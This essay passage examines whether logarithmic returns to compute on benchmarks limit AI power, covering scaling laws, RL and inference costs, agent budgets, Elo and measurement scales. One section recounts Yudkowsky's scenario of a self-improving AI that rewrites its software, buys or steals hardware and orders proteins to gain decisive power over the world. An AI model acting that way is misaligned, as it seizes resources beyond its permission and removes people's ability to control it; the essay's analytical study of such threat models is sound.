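# Do diminishing benchmark returns to compute imply diminishing returns to real-world power?

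## What is the argument that costly intelligence limits takeover?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems tend to improve when their developers give them more computing power, but each roughly equal improvement requires multiplying the amount spent. Some writers infer that AI could not take control of the world from people, because an AI far more intelligent than people would cost too much or have too small an advantage over them. This argument uses engineering costs to support a claim about conflict, and it relies on several terms that sound alike but mean different things.

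Compute is the number of calculations that go into an AI system. Developers use training compute to build the system and inference compute to run it. A system that works on a problem for an hour uses far more inference compute than one that answers at once. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few thousand exam questions. Researchers often find that benchmark scores show logarithmic returns to compute, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Suppose a system scores 50% after a $1 million training run, 60% after a $10 million run and 70% after a $100 million run. The first ten extra points cost $9 million and the next ten cost $90 million.

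Returns diminish when each extra unit of input adds less output than the one before. Logarithmic returns are a severe case. A power law with an exponent below 1, where output is proportional to the input raised to that exponent, is milder. If output grew with the square root of compute (an exponent of 0.5), a millionfold increase in compute would multiply output by a thousand. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of output, so a millionfold increase would add that amount six times. People call both cases "diminishing returns", so the phrase alone doesn't specify how much output a very large amount of compute would produce.

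Raw compute also understates progress, because newer algorithms achieve more with each calculation. Effective compute corrects for this by measuring how much compute an older method would need to reach the same performance. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates that compute per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. The product is about 11, which the report rounds down to a tenfold yearly increase in effective compute. Under logarithmic returns, that increase produces one step of improvement a year.

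Capability is how well a system performs cognitive tasks. Power is the ability to bring about outcomes in the world, including when others resist. A chess program can beat every grandmaster and still have almost no power, while a general of ordinary intelligence may have enough to overthrow a government. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". They observe that people today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors but control far more of their surroundings because of knowledge and tools.

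Games are a rare case in which a measure of ability directly predicts success against an opponent. Chess players and chess programs carry an Elo rating, and the difference *d* between two ratings gives the stronger side's expected score, with a win counting 1 and a draw one half:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

A chess rating lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, a lead of 400 gives 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The expected score depends only on the gap, so it is the same for two beginners 400 points apart as for two grandmasters 400 points apart. But chess players start with the same pieces and follow the same rules, unlike the sides in a political conflict.

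A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder overcome all opposition and control the future. A takeover happens when an AI system, or a group using one, gains control that others cannot reverse. A company could have a decisive strategic advantage and never use it to take over. A takeover could also happen without any lead in intelligence if, for example, an army had already handed its weapons to an AI system of modest ability.

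### The argument in premises

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows:

1. Each further step in capability costs a multiple of the last.
2. Power rises no faster than capability.
3. Nobody can pay for many steps beyond the human level.
4. So no AI system, and no group using one, gains overwhelming power.

The forum post *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* illustrates how cost could limit intelligence. It imagines a general AI with an intelligence of 200 points that draws one kilowatt of electricity, and supposes that a few more points would take ten times as much power. Six such steps would bring the machine to a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The post expects that larger models may become "prohibitively expensive" for what they add long before that point.

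The best-measured premise is that each step in intelligence takes a multiple of the resources needed for the last. Direct evidence comes from scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate a system's performance to its compute and data, and from the amounts spent on successive models. Even people with an interest in promoting AI accept the premise. Sam Altman (2025), the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in the blog post *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it".

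The argument depends much more on the claim that power rises no faster than capability, because capability has no natural unit. Suppose that ten times the compute adds one point to some score. If each point doubled its holder's power, power would follow a power law in compute with an exponent of about 0.3. If each point multiplied power by ten, power would grow in proportion to compute, with no diminishing returns. Altman goes further and describes the social and economic value of linearly rising intelligence as "super-exponential". However, he offers no measurements, he runs a company that needs investors to believe the claim, and economic value is different from power over opponents. Better tests compare ability with results in games, paid work, scientific discovery, forecasting and persuasion, and among people and species of differing intelligence. Gwern Branwen disputes a similar premise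 in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, arguing that small advantages can win large prizes in a competition.

Whether anyone can afford a given level of intelligence depends on the date as well as on how quickly returns to compute diminish. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if compute costs fell fourfold a year, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. A developer can also run many copies of a system after paying to train it once, and AI systems may do research that makes their successors cheaper. Falling prices can both help and hinder a takeover, however, because they make the next step in capability more affordable while giving rivals and defenders access to the previous one.

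Even if all this is true, the conclusion also depends on the assumption that overwhelming power takes a lead of many steps. If two or three steps are enough, the fact that nobody can afford the tenth doesn't prevent a takeover. Benchmarks don't test this assumption, but it can be checked against past cases in which a modest lead in technology or organisation brought control over others.

### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

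Yudkowsky (2013), an opponent of the argument, gave an early and careful statement of it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He started from an argument that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good reasoned that a machine able to surpass people in every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Yudkowsky treated this as a question about returns on investment, asking how much more ability a system gains when it uses its gains so far to improve itself further.

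Yudkowsky sorted the possible answers using a number from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of neutrons that one neutron goes on to produce through fission. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In the first reactor, at Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases at once, had been enough by themselves to bring *k* to 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth therefore depends on both the size of the return and the speed of reinvestment. An AI that must wait for new chip factories resembles the pile with its delayed neutrons, while one that can rewrite its own code resembles the prompt case. Yudkowsky meant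 this as an illustration and said explicitly that he was not arguing from analogy.

The "intelligence fizzle" is the case where *k* is below 1. The argument for it is that, for most interesting tasks, "it requires exponentially greater investment of computing power to gain a linear return", because the number of possibilities to search is exponentially vast and the easy discoveries run out early. An AI that invests *w* units of work in improving itself therefore gets back log(*w*). It reinvests and gets log(*w* + log(*w*)), and so on. With *w* at 1,000 and logarithms to base ten, the sequence runs 3, 3.0013, 3.0013, so reinvestment adds almost nothing. In Yudkowsky's scenario for this argument, engineers can build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies do only logarithmically more work than one, and people remain cheaper to employ. Chip makers stop building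 new factories because faster chips accomplish little more than the old ones, and life goes on mostly as before for centuries.

In the "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as it arguably is for the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for many decades by reinvesting its own output. Any single AI contributes little compared with billions of people, so AI improves mainly through the contributions of the whole economy. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description. Change could still be fast, since Hanson had predicted that the economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year. But the gains are spread across many owners and machines, and people have some chance to react.

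In an "intelligence explosion", prompt *k* is far above 1. Humans have never been able to use the gains from farming, science or computing to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could use its gains to make that kind of improvement to itself. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the first system to sustain such growth rewrites its software, buys or steals more hardware, works out how to predict protein structures, and emails laboratories to order custom proteins for building molecular factories. It ends up more powerful than the rest of the world economy, which would be a decisive strategic advantage on any definition. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has since largely solved protein structure prediction, and this has not led to molecular factories. AlphaFold 2 is a specialised tool without aims of its own, so this hardly refutes the scenario, but it does show that the claim that solving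 such a problem leads to real-world power needs separate support.

Yudkowsky's case against the fizzle rests partly on examples of growth that follow different patterns. In chess, exponentially more computing power produces only a linear rise in a program's Elo rating. The computer scientist Edward Felten, writing for Princeton CITP in 2018, used this pattern to argue against the explosion. Intel, by contrast, spent exponentially more on research and got exponentially faster chips, and chip speed doubled in less time than spending did. Yudkowsky concluded that no single law governs returns on thought. He also argued that the evolution of human intelligence shows no sign of each improvement taking ten times as long as the last. These points seriously weaken the case for the fizzle as a general law. They give much weaker support to the explosion, and Yudkowsky himself conceded that his model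 made only vague qualitative predictions.

### Slow progress, no explosion, no decisive power

The fizzle scenario starts from logarithmic returns to self-improvement, but it also relies on assumptions about wages, chip factories and the state of science to conclude that ordinary life will continue for centuries. Yudkowsky noted that whether his arguments implied his scenarios could be disputed. Later writers have drawn at least three different conclusions from rising costs, any of which can be true while another is false: that AI will improve slowly, that it will not improve itself explosively, and that it will not gain decisive power.

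Slow improvement delays AI capabilities but does not set a ceiling on them. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. It had reported exponential growth in this "time horizon" since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found that its steepest point had already passed. They wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and made no rigorous forecast of their own. Their curve also tracks progress over time, so it reflects how fast budgets grew and algorithms improved as well as how much each step cost. Genewein and colleagues, who expect effective compute to keep growing for some years, think capability could rise linearly, exponentially or anywhere between. Even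 linear growth can pass the human level, with one developer ahead of the others when it does, though slower growth gives the others valuable time to respond.

An intelligence explosion needs feedback that keeps raising the rate of growth; fast progress alone is not enough. The philosopher David Chalmers stated the condition as a "proportionality thesis": a given increase in intelligence must yield an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Chalmers also listed diminishing returns as a possible obstacle, according to Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). Ramez Naam later modelled minds that become harder to design as they become more intelligent. Toby Walsh's *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gives the simplest version of the obstacle. If each generation of AI gains half as much as the one before, a system can improve itself forever without exceeding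 twice its original intelligence. Logarithmic returns are a different kind of obstacle, because a logarithm has no upper limit.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a more recent model, in which whether an explosion occurs depends on *r*\*, the returns to AI-assisted research after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. If *r*\* is above 1, there is an explosion. If it is exactly 1, the growth rate settles at a positive constant, which is ordinary exponential growth. If it is below 1, the growth rate falls but technology keeps advancing. A great deal of progress is therefore possible without an explosion, as with computer chips. According to an online summary of *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, while hardware capacity kept doubling about every two years. The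 industry sustained that pace by spending more on research.

Decisive power depends on how far one party is ahead of everyone else and on what that lead lets it do. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues from the cost of progress. Spending on AI research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year between 2020 and 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, shrank from 16.1 points to 3.6. El Louadi takes this as evidence that AI does not amplify itself, and treats that as a reason to doubt that AI threatens human survival. But gains on an exam with a maximum of 100% must shrink as scores approach the top, regardless of how ability is changing. El Louadi's data also stop in November 2025, before AI produced the proofs that Genewein and colleagues list, including one of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the limits of quantum speed-ups. Even if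 the spending figures did show that self-improvement had failed, they would not show how much control a system could win with the ability it already had.

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similarly reassuring view of takeover through an argument that, unlike the one from cost, would still hold if the price of intelligence collapsed. They accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they dispute that greater capability will lead to greater power. They expect people working with AI to match AI alone at most tasks that matter, and they think auditing, monitoring and limits on access can keep a capable system from acquiring much control.

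## How fast do the costs of better AI scores rise?

Two sets of curves provide most of the evidence that each step in AI ability takes a multiple of the resources used for the last one. The first plots a model's error in predicting text against its training compute, and the second plots test scores against the compute used for training or for answering. Prediction error and test scores respond differently to compute, and the price of reaching a score also depends on whether anyone has reached it before.

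### Prediction error and training compute

In pretraining, a language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error, called the loss, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

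In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss *L* falls as a power of training compute *C*, with *k* a constant:

$$L = k\,C^{-0.05}$$

Multiplying compute by *m* multiplies the loss by *m* to the power −0.05. Halving the loss therefore requires

$$m = 2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20} \approx 1{,}000{,}000$$

The philosopher Toby Ord works through this example in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He points out that in the 2020 paper's graph, compute rises a millionfold while loss falls from 6 to 3. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 11%. The 2020 paper's laws for other inputs imply that halving the loss takes about 2,000 times the training data, or 8,000 times the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

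Ord finds it paradoxical that developers treated these results as good news, since computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if its cost grew as the 20th power of the quality they wanted. But the early models were so cheap that a large company could afford to spend thousands of times more, and Ord grants that a model's financial and practical value may rise much faster than its accuracy. His essay thus supports the premise that costs rise steeply, but it doesn't settle how much the extra accuracy is worth.

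Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the law in 2022. They found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on, and their own model, Chinchilla, did better with 70 billion parameters and more data. They also fitted a different equation, in which *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

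The constant *E* is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. On a graph with two logarithmic axes, the 2020 law is a straight line, whereas this one flattens out. Ord reads the flattening as even worse scaling, which is right for the total loss, but the loss above *E* falls faster than the 2020 law suggests. With the fitted exponents (0.34 for size and 0.28 for data) and the best split between size and data, it falls as roughly the 0.15th power of compute, so halving it takes about 90 times the compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes scaling laws as regularities measured over a controlled family of experiments, so these numbers are not universal constants.

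Companies rarely publish the loss of their best models, but OpenAI did so in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that AI developers use loss as a shared measure. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line with one bend to the figures and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

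Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) says that the scaling-up of pretraining had stalled. Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) takes OpenAI's data as evidence against a plateau. The two claims are compatible, because OpenAI plotted loss against time, and better methods can lower loss without more compute. Anthropic's loss has also fallen, yet the company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and many took far fewer, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Ord puts the figure for GPT-4, released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵. On those figures, most of the 2026 models used less than five times as much compute as GPT-4, so better data and algorithms probably account for much of the improvement.

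### Why test scores trace an S-curve

A lower loss doesn't guarantee a higher score. Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), noting that loss doesn't capture what a model learns after pretraining. Anthropic's figures, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), include three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss but scores of 130, 133 and 140 on an index of overall capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored much lower on the index, 137 against 149.

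Test scores also have a floor and a ceiling. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by four. A model that starts at 1.5% then moves through 6%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 94% and 98%. These scores form an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. A tenfold increase adds about 4 points at either end and 30 points near the middle, although its effect on the odds never changes. The curve is close to a straight line between 20% and 80%, which is why many published charts look logarithmic.

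Scoring rules can make scores rise faster than the underlying skill. If a model must write a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right 80% of the time, it gets the whole answer right 11% of the time. At 95% per digit, it gets the whole answer right 60% of the time. *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023) uses this multiplication to explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, even when the underlying skill improves gradually.

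Scores on MMLU, the exam that El Louadi cited, rose slowly, then quickly, then leveled off. Random guessing would score 25%. The newsletter Understanding AI gives scores of 32.4% for GPT-2, 43.9% for GPT-3 and 86.4% for GPT-4. Ord estimates that each of these models used about 70 times as much compute as the one before. The score rose 11.5 points with the first 70-fold increase and 42.5 with the second, though the models differed in more than compute. GPT-4.1 then reached only 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly.

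### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Since late 2024, developers have relied heavily on a second stage of training called reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts problems, often ones whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The resulting "reasoning models" write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which takes more inference compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that the best reasoning models gained 14 points a year on an index that combines many benchmarks, compared with 6 for other models.

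With o1, its first reasoning model, OpenAI published two charts plotting accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, against RL compute and against inference compute. Ord compares the slopes in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, so the odds rose fourfold per tenfold increase, as in the example above. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from 33% to 66%, doubling the odds per tenfold increase. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times the RL compute. OpenAI's data for the later o3 model show a roughly similar rate, with a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raising the score from 26% to 88%.

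Ord then estimates how much more RL compute would produce a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each such generation used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the last. Earlier studies suggest that matching that gain through inference takes a 1,000-fold increase in compute. RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, so it would take a millionfold increase. Scaling up RL added little to total training compute at first only because RL started so small. Raising it tenfold might increase the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the compute used for pretraining. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025, and Ord concluded that RL could not deliver gains with little added compute for much longer.

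Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) cautions against relying on the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes and Ord had to infer the slopes from a handful of points. The slope also depends on the training method. In one set of smaller experiments, a newer RL algorithm had more than twice the slope of an older one. *The Scaling Paradox* makes the broader claim that better algorithms lower the cost of a given result without making the cost curve less steep, but for RL, at least, the steepness can change. Epoch AI does accept Ord's observation that RL improves performance largely by letting models make good use of longer chains of reasoning.

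Ord measured that effect by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the model he assumed it was built from. He split the improvement on each test into the gain when answers were the same length, which he credited to RL, and the further gain from longer answers.

| Test | Gain from RL (points) | Gain from longer working (points) | Share from longer working |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
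| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the first test, the longer working was up to 30 times the original length. A developer pays for training once, but the extra tokens add to the cost of every answer. The results cover only two models, both from one company. Ord also notes that an S-curve would fit better than his straight lines near 100%, though he expects longer working to matter most either way.

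Training and inference compute can partly substitute for each other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes accuracy as a function of a weighted sum of their logarithms, and gives the example of a model with 7 billion parameters matching one with 70 billion on reasoning tasks by using 64 times as many tokens. The small model uses about a tenth as much compute per token, so it needs roughly six times as much per answer. This substitution has limits, because errors build up in very long chains of reasoning and can lower accuracy.

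### What agents gain from a larger budget

An AI agent, which works in many steps, using tools and checking results as it goes, can cost far more to run than a model answering an exam question. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord used METR's chart of time horizon against cost to calculate each agent's cost for work that would take a person an hour. At their most economical, the agents cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 for a human engineer. Extra spending brought more than proportional gains up to each agent's most economical point, and diminishing returns after it. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks at the limit of its ability, half of which it failed.

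Models that could handle longer tasks also tended to cost more per hour, which Ord takes as moderate evidence that the hourly price of frontier performance is rising. But the chart covers few models, and METR had only estimated the prices of OpenAI's. Token budgets also affect scores. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the length of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each one. Longer tasks needed more tokens, so a test with a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first and can make an agent look less capable than it is.

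*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of agents at large token budgets. The researchers gave four agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as speeding up a program or packing shapes into a small space. These problems have no known best answer, so scores aren't capped at 100%. The researchers recorded the best solution found within each budget, then compared solutions to calculate Elo ratings.

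They judged the agents against a simple strategy of starting afresh many times and keeping the best attempt. This strategy gains exactly 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute. Suppose one team makes ten independent attempts and another makes one. Each of the 11 attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first team wins with probability 10/11, which is the expected score for a 400-point lead. The result holds for any problem on which attempts are independent and never tie.

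Several agents beat this rate at small budgets because they learned from their earlier attempts. Their gains shrank as budgets grew, and when Liu and colleagues pooled the problems, all four agents had fallen below 400 points per tenfold increase by the largest budgets. On one packing problem, splitting the 100 million tokens among three separate sessions beat a single long session by 264 points. The best human entrants in a programming contest kept improving for days and overtook the agents, which had levelled off within a day. Human problem-solving therefore doesn't have to follow the agents' curve, and that curve might change if agents had a better way to use what they learned in earlier attempts. The ratings depend on how often one solution beats another, not by how much, so they don't measure what a 400-point gain is worth in practice.

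Other studies of agents also find diminishing returns. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models and found that performance levelled off as runs got longer. Running several attempts in parallel helped less than it could have, because the models often failed to recognise which of their answers was right. This is less of a problem in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, where a computer scores every attempt.

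### Reaching a score first and reaching it again

All these curves describe the cost of pushing a given method further, but once a model has reached a score, matching it soon gets much cheaper. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score, at a third of the total cost despite its higher price per token. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a fixed capability generally falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year.

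That rate doesn't apply to the next score that no model has reached yet. Part of the saving comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, so someone must first build a larger model that reaches the score. Distilled models also do unusually well on benchmarks compared with other work, so the true fall in price may be smaller.

### What CSET projected in 2023

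Projections from December 2023 show how misleading a scaling curve can be when used to estimate costs. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) took OpenAI's curve for the performance of GPT-4 and earlier models on 23 fairly easy programming problems. He converted compute into dollars by assuming that GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train, then extended the curve.

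| Training cost | Projected share of programs that work |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 64% |
| $100 million | 74% |
| $1 billion | about 80% |
| $1 trillion | just over 91% |
| more than $1 quadrillion | 94.4% |

The last row was already out of date when Lohn wrote. The record on the full set of problems was 94.4%, held by a system that ran on GPT-4. Its builders had adapted a $100 million model to reach a score that, according to the curve, would cost more than ten million times as much. Lohn pointed this out and concluded that ingenuity was outperforming investment. His curve estimates the return to making models bigger while changing nothing else, but developers change other things too.

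Lohn also argued that growth in compute for the largest models was slowing and that companies had become more reluctant to spend. The claim about compute has held up fairly well, at least at Anthropic. At the rental prices Lohn used, 10²⁶ calculations would cost between about $250 million and $700 million, so most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall below the billion-dollar run in his table. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) had projected that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027. But the reluctance to spend did not last. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

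Training runs of that size can account for only a small part of such a bill. Ord noted in 2025 that the major companies were already starting to spend more on running models for customers than on training them. Lohn estimates that spending 100 times as much on training produces a larger model that costs ten times as much to run. A company with many customers therefore has good reason to keep its models small and look for improvements elsewhere, even when it could afford a much larger training run.

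## Does a logarithmic curve show that returns are diminishing?

When every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points to a score, each point takes more compute than the last. This doesn't imply that each gain in what people can do with the system also takes more compute, because that depends on how the score relates to results. A 2018 dispute over chess ratings showed how much the conclusion depends on the choice of scale.

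### The straight line of chess ratings

In January 2018 the computer scientist Edward Felten argued, in a series of posts for Princeton's centre for information technology policy, that AI was unlikely to improve itself explosively. His main evidence was a graph of chess programs' Elo ratings, which had risen in a nearly straight line since the 1980s. Over the same period computing power had grown by about 60% a year, and Felten thought algorithms had improved at a similar exponential rate. Exponential growth in the inputs had produced only linear growth in Elo, which he called the natural measure of chess skill.

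Felten then asked what would happen if designing better machines were like playing chess. A machine's skill as a designer would rise only with the logarithm of its intelligence. If that skill sets the speed at which intelligence *I* grows over time *T*, then

$$\frac{dI}{dT} \propto \log I$$

and intelligence grows roughly as *T* log *T*, barely faster than a straight line. Felten admitted that nobody can be sure machine design works this way. He found it very plausible, though, and thought that people who expect an explosion have the burden of showing otherwise.

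Some readers objected that a straight line in Elo is really an exponential improvement in quality. Felten set out their point in a follow-up post, CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*. Take each player's rating *R* and replace it with

$$S = 10^{R/400}$$

Felten called the exponentiated rating "ExpElo". Elo predicts results from the difference between two ratings, and ExpElo predicts the same results from their ratio, so a player with twice an opponent's *S* has odds of 2 to 1. Felten put the programs' historical gain at about 50 Elo points a year, which is equivalent to *S* growing 33% a year. Over 30 years, that adds 1,500 points to the Elo rating and multiplies *S* by about 5,600.

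Felten accepted all of this. He wrote that anyone can turn a line into an exponential by exponentiating the measure, or an exponential into a line by taking logarithms, so the question is which measure is more natural. He chose Elo because Arpad Elo had proposed it long before the debate about AI and chess officials had adopted it. The US Chess Federation also sorts players into classes (master, expert, A, B and so on) that are each 200 points wide.

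This is good evidence that Elo is a convenient scale for running chess tournaments. A gap of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76 at every level, so a player knows what to expect from an opponent one class down. But the even spacing of the classes doesn't make each promotion worth the same to the player, and it has no bearing on what a better machine designer could accomplish. When a reader, Sami Liedes, objected that chess results only rank players and that any number attached to them is arbitrary, Felten replied that this was "arguably correct for chess". He said other tasks have clearer natural measures, such as the error rate in image recognition.

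But error rates are open to the same dispute. Suppose an image classifier's error rate falls from 10% to 1% and then to 0.1%. The first improvement removes nine errors per hundred images and the second removes fewer than one, so returns look steeply diminishing to someone who pays for each mistake. Yet the average number of images between errors rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000, which matters more to someone who needs a long run without any mistakes.

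### What kind of scale is a test score?

An ordinal scale only ranks things, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal gaps stand for equal differences, but the zero is arbitrary, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so "twice as long" has a definite meaning. Saying that returns are diminishing compares the size of one gain with the next, which requires at least an interval scale, and saying that one system is "twice as intelligent" as another requires a ratio scale.

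If a scale is ordinal, meaning that it only ranks systems, relabelling it can turn diminishing returns into increasing ones. Suppose three successive systems answer 80%, 90% and 95% of questions correctly, so the gains are 10 points and then 5. Converting these scores to odds keeps the systems in the same order but gives 4 to 1, 9 to 1 and 19 to 1, so the gains are 5 and then 10.

Even Elo has a ceiling in chess, because nobody can play better than perfectly. To estimate it, Felten imagined a player who makes an imperfect move in 1% of positions, in games of 50 moves a side. She errs about once every two games, so she plays about half her games perfectly and should score at least 25% against a perfect opponent. Her rating is therefore no more than about 200 points below perfection. Ken Regan's research put the ceiling at around 3600, when the program Stockfish was rated near 3400 and DeepMind's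 AlphaZero perhaps near 3500, and Felten expected ratings to level off within a few years. Such a plateau would reflect the limited room for skill in chess, so it would be weak evidence about returns to intelligence in activities with more room.

Psychologists developed item response theory to compare people who have taken different tests. Each question has a difficulty *D* and a slope α, which describes how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers. A person with ability θ answers correctly with probability

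$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\theta-D)}}$$

With a slope of 1, someone whose ability is one unit below a question's difficulty has a 27% chance of answering it correctly, someone level with it has a 50% chance, and someone two units above it has an 88% chance. This is the Elo formula with the question as the opponent. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit everyone's answers.

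Epoch AI builds its Capabilities Index this way from about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, treating each benchmark as a single question. Few models have scores on both the oldest and the newest benchmarks, but models with scores on some of each link them, so the index can keep rising after any one benchmark reaches its ceiling.

The index doesn't escape the problem with Elo. If *S* stands for *e* to the power θ and *T* for *e* to the power *D*, the equation becomes

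$$p = \frac{S^{\alpha}}{S^{\alpha}+T^{\alpha}}$$

Both versions predict the same scores, so the data can't show which is right, yet when θ rises linearly, *S* rises exponentially. Even the spacing of θ depends on assuming that all benchmarks follow curves of the same basic shape, and real benchmarks fit that shape only roughly.

This matters when people use the index to judge whether progress has sped up or slowed down. Its frontier, the line traced by the best models at each date, became about twice as steep in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time, and they separated models more sharply than older tests had. Faster progress, more sensitive tests, or both could therefore have made the line steeper. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, points out that the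 2024 change came from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's line steepened only in late 2025. The delay makes it less likely that new tests explain the whole change, but doesn't rule that out, because tests of long reasoning would favour whichever company first trained its models for it.

The same choice is even starker with METR's time horizon. On METR's tasks, each additional 6 percentage points of tasks solved corresponds to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. The same results can therefore form a straight line or an exponential, depending on whether the graph shows the share of tasks solved or the time horizon. METR's estimate was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, that single update was a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. That ranking might make sense to an employer who pays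 by the hour, but it seems absurd as a description of how far AI research had come.

### From points to value

The way out is to ask directly how the value of a system changes with compute. Value here can mean money, discoveries, games won or anything else a person wants from the system. Suppose a score *s* has logarithmic returns to compute *C*, and value *V* rises exponentially with the score:

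$$s = a + b\log_{10} C \qquad\qquad V = e^{ks}$$

The constant *b* is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in compute, and *k* describes how quickly value grows with each point. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$V = e^{ka}\,e^{kb\log_{10}C} = e^{ka}\,C^{\,kb/\ln 10}$$

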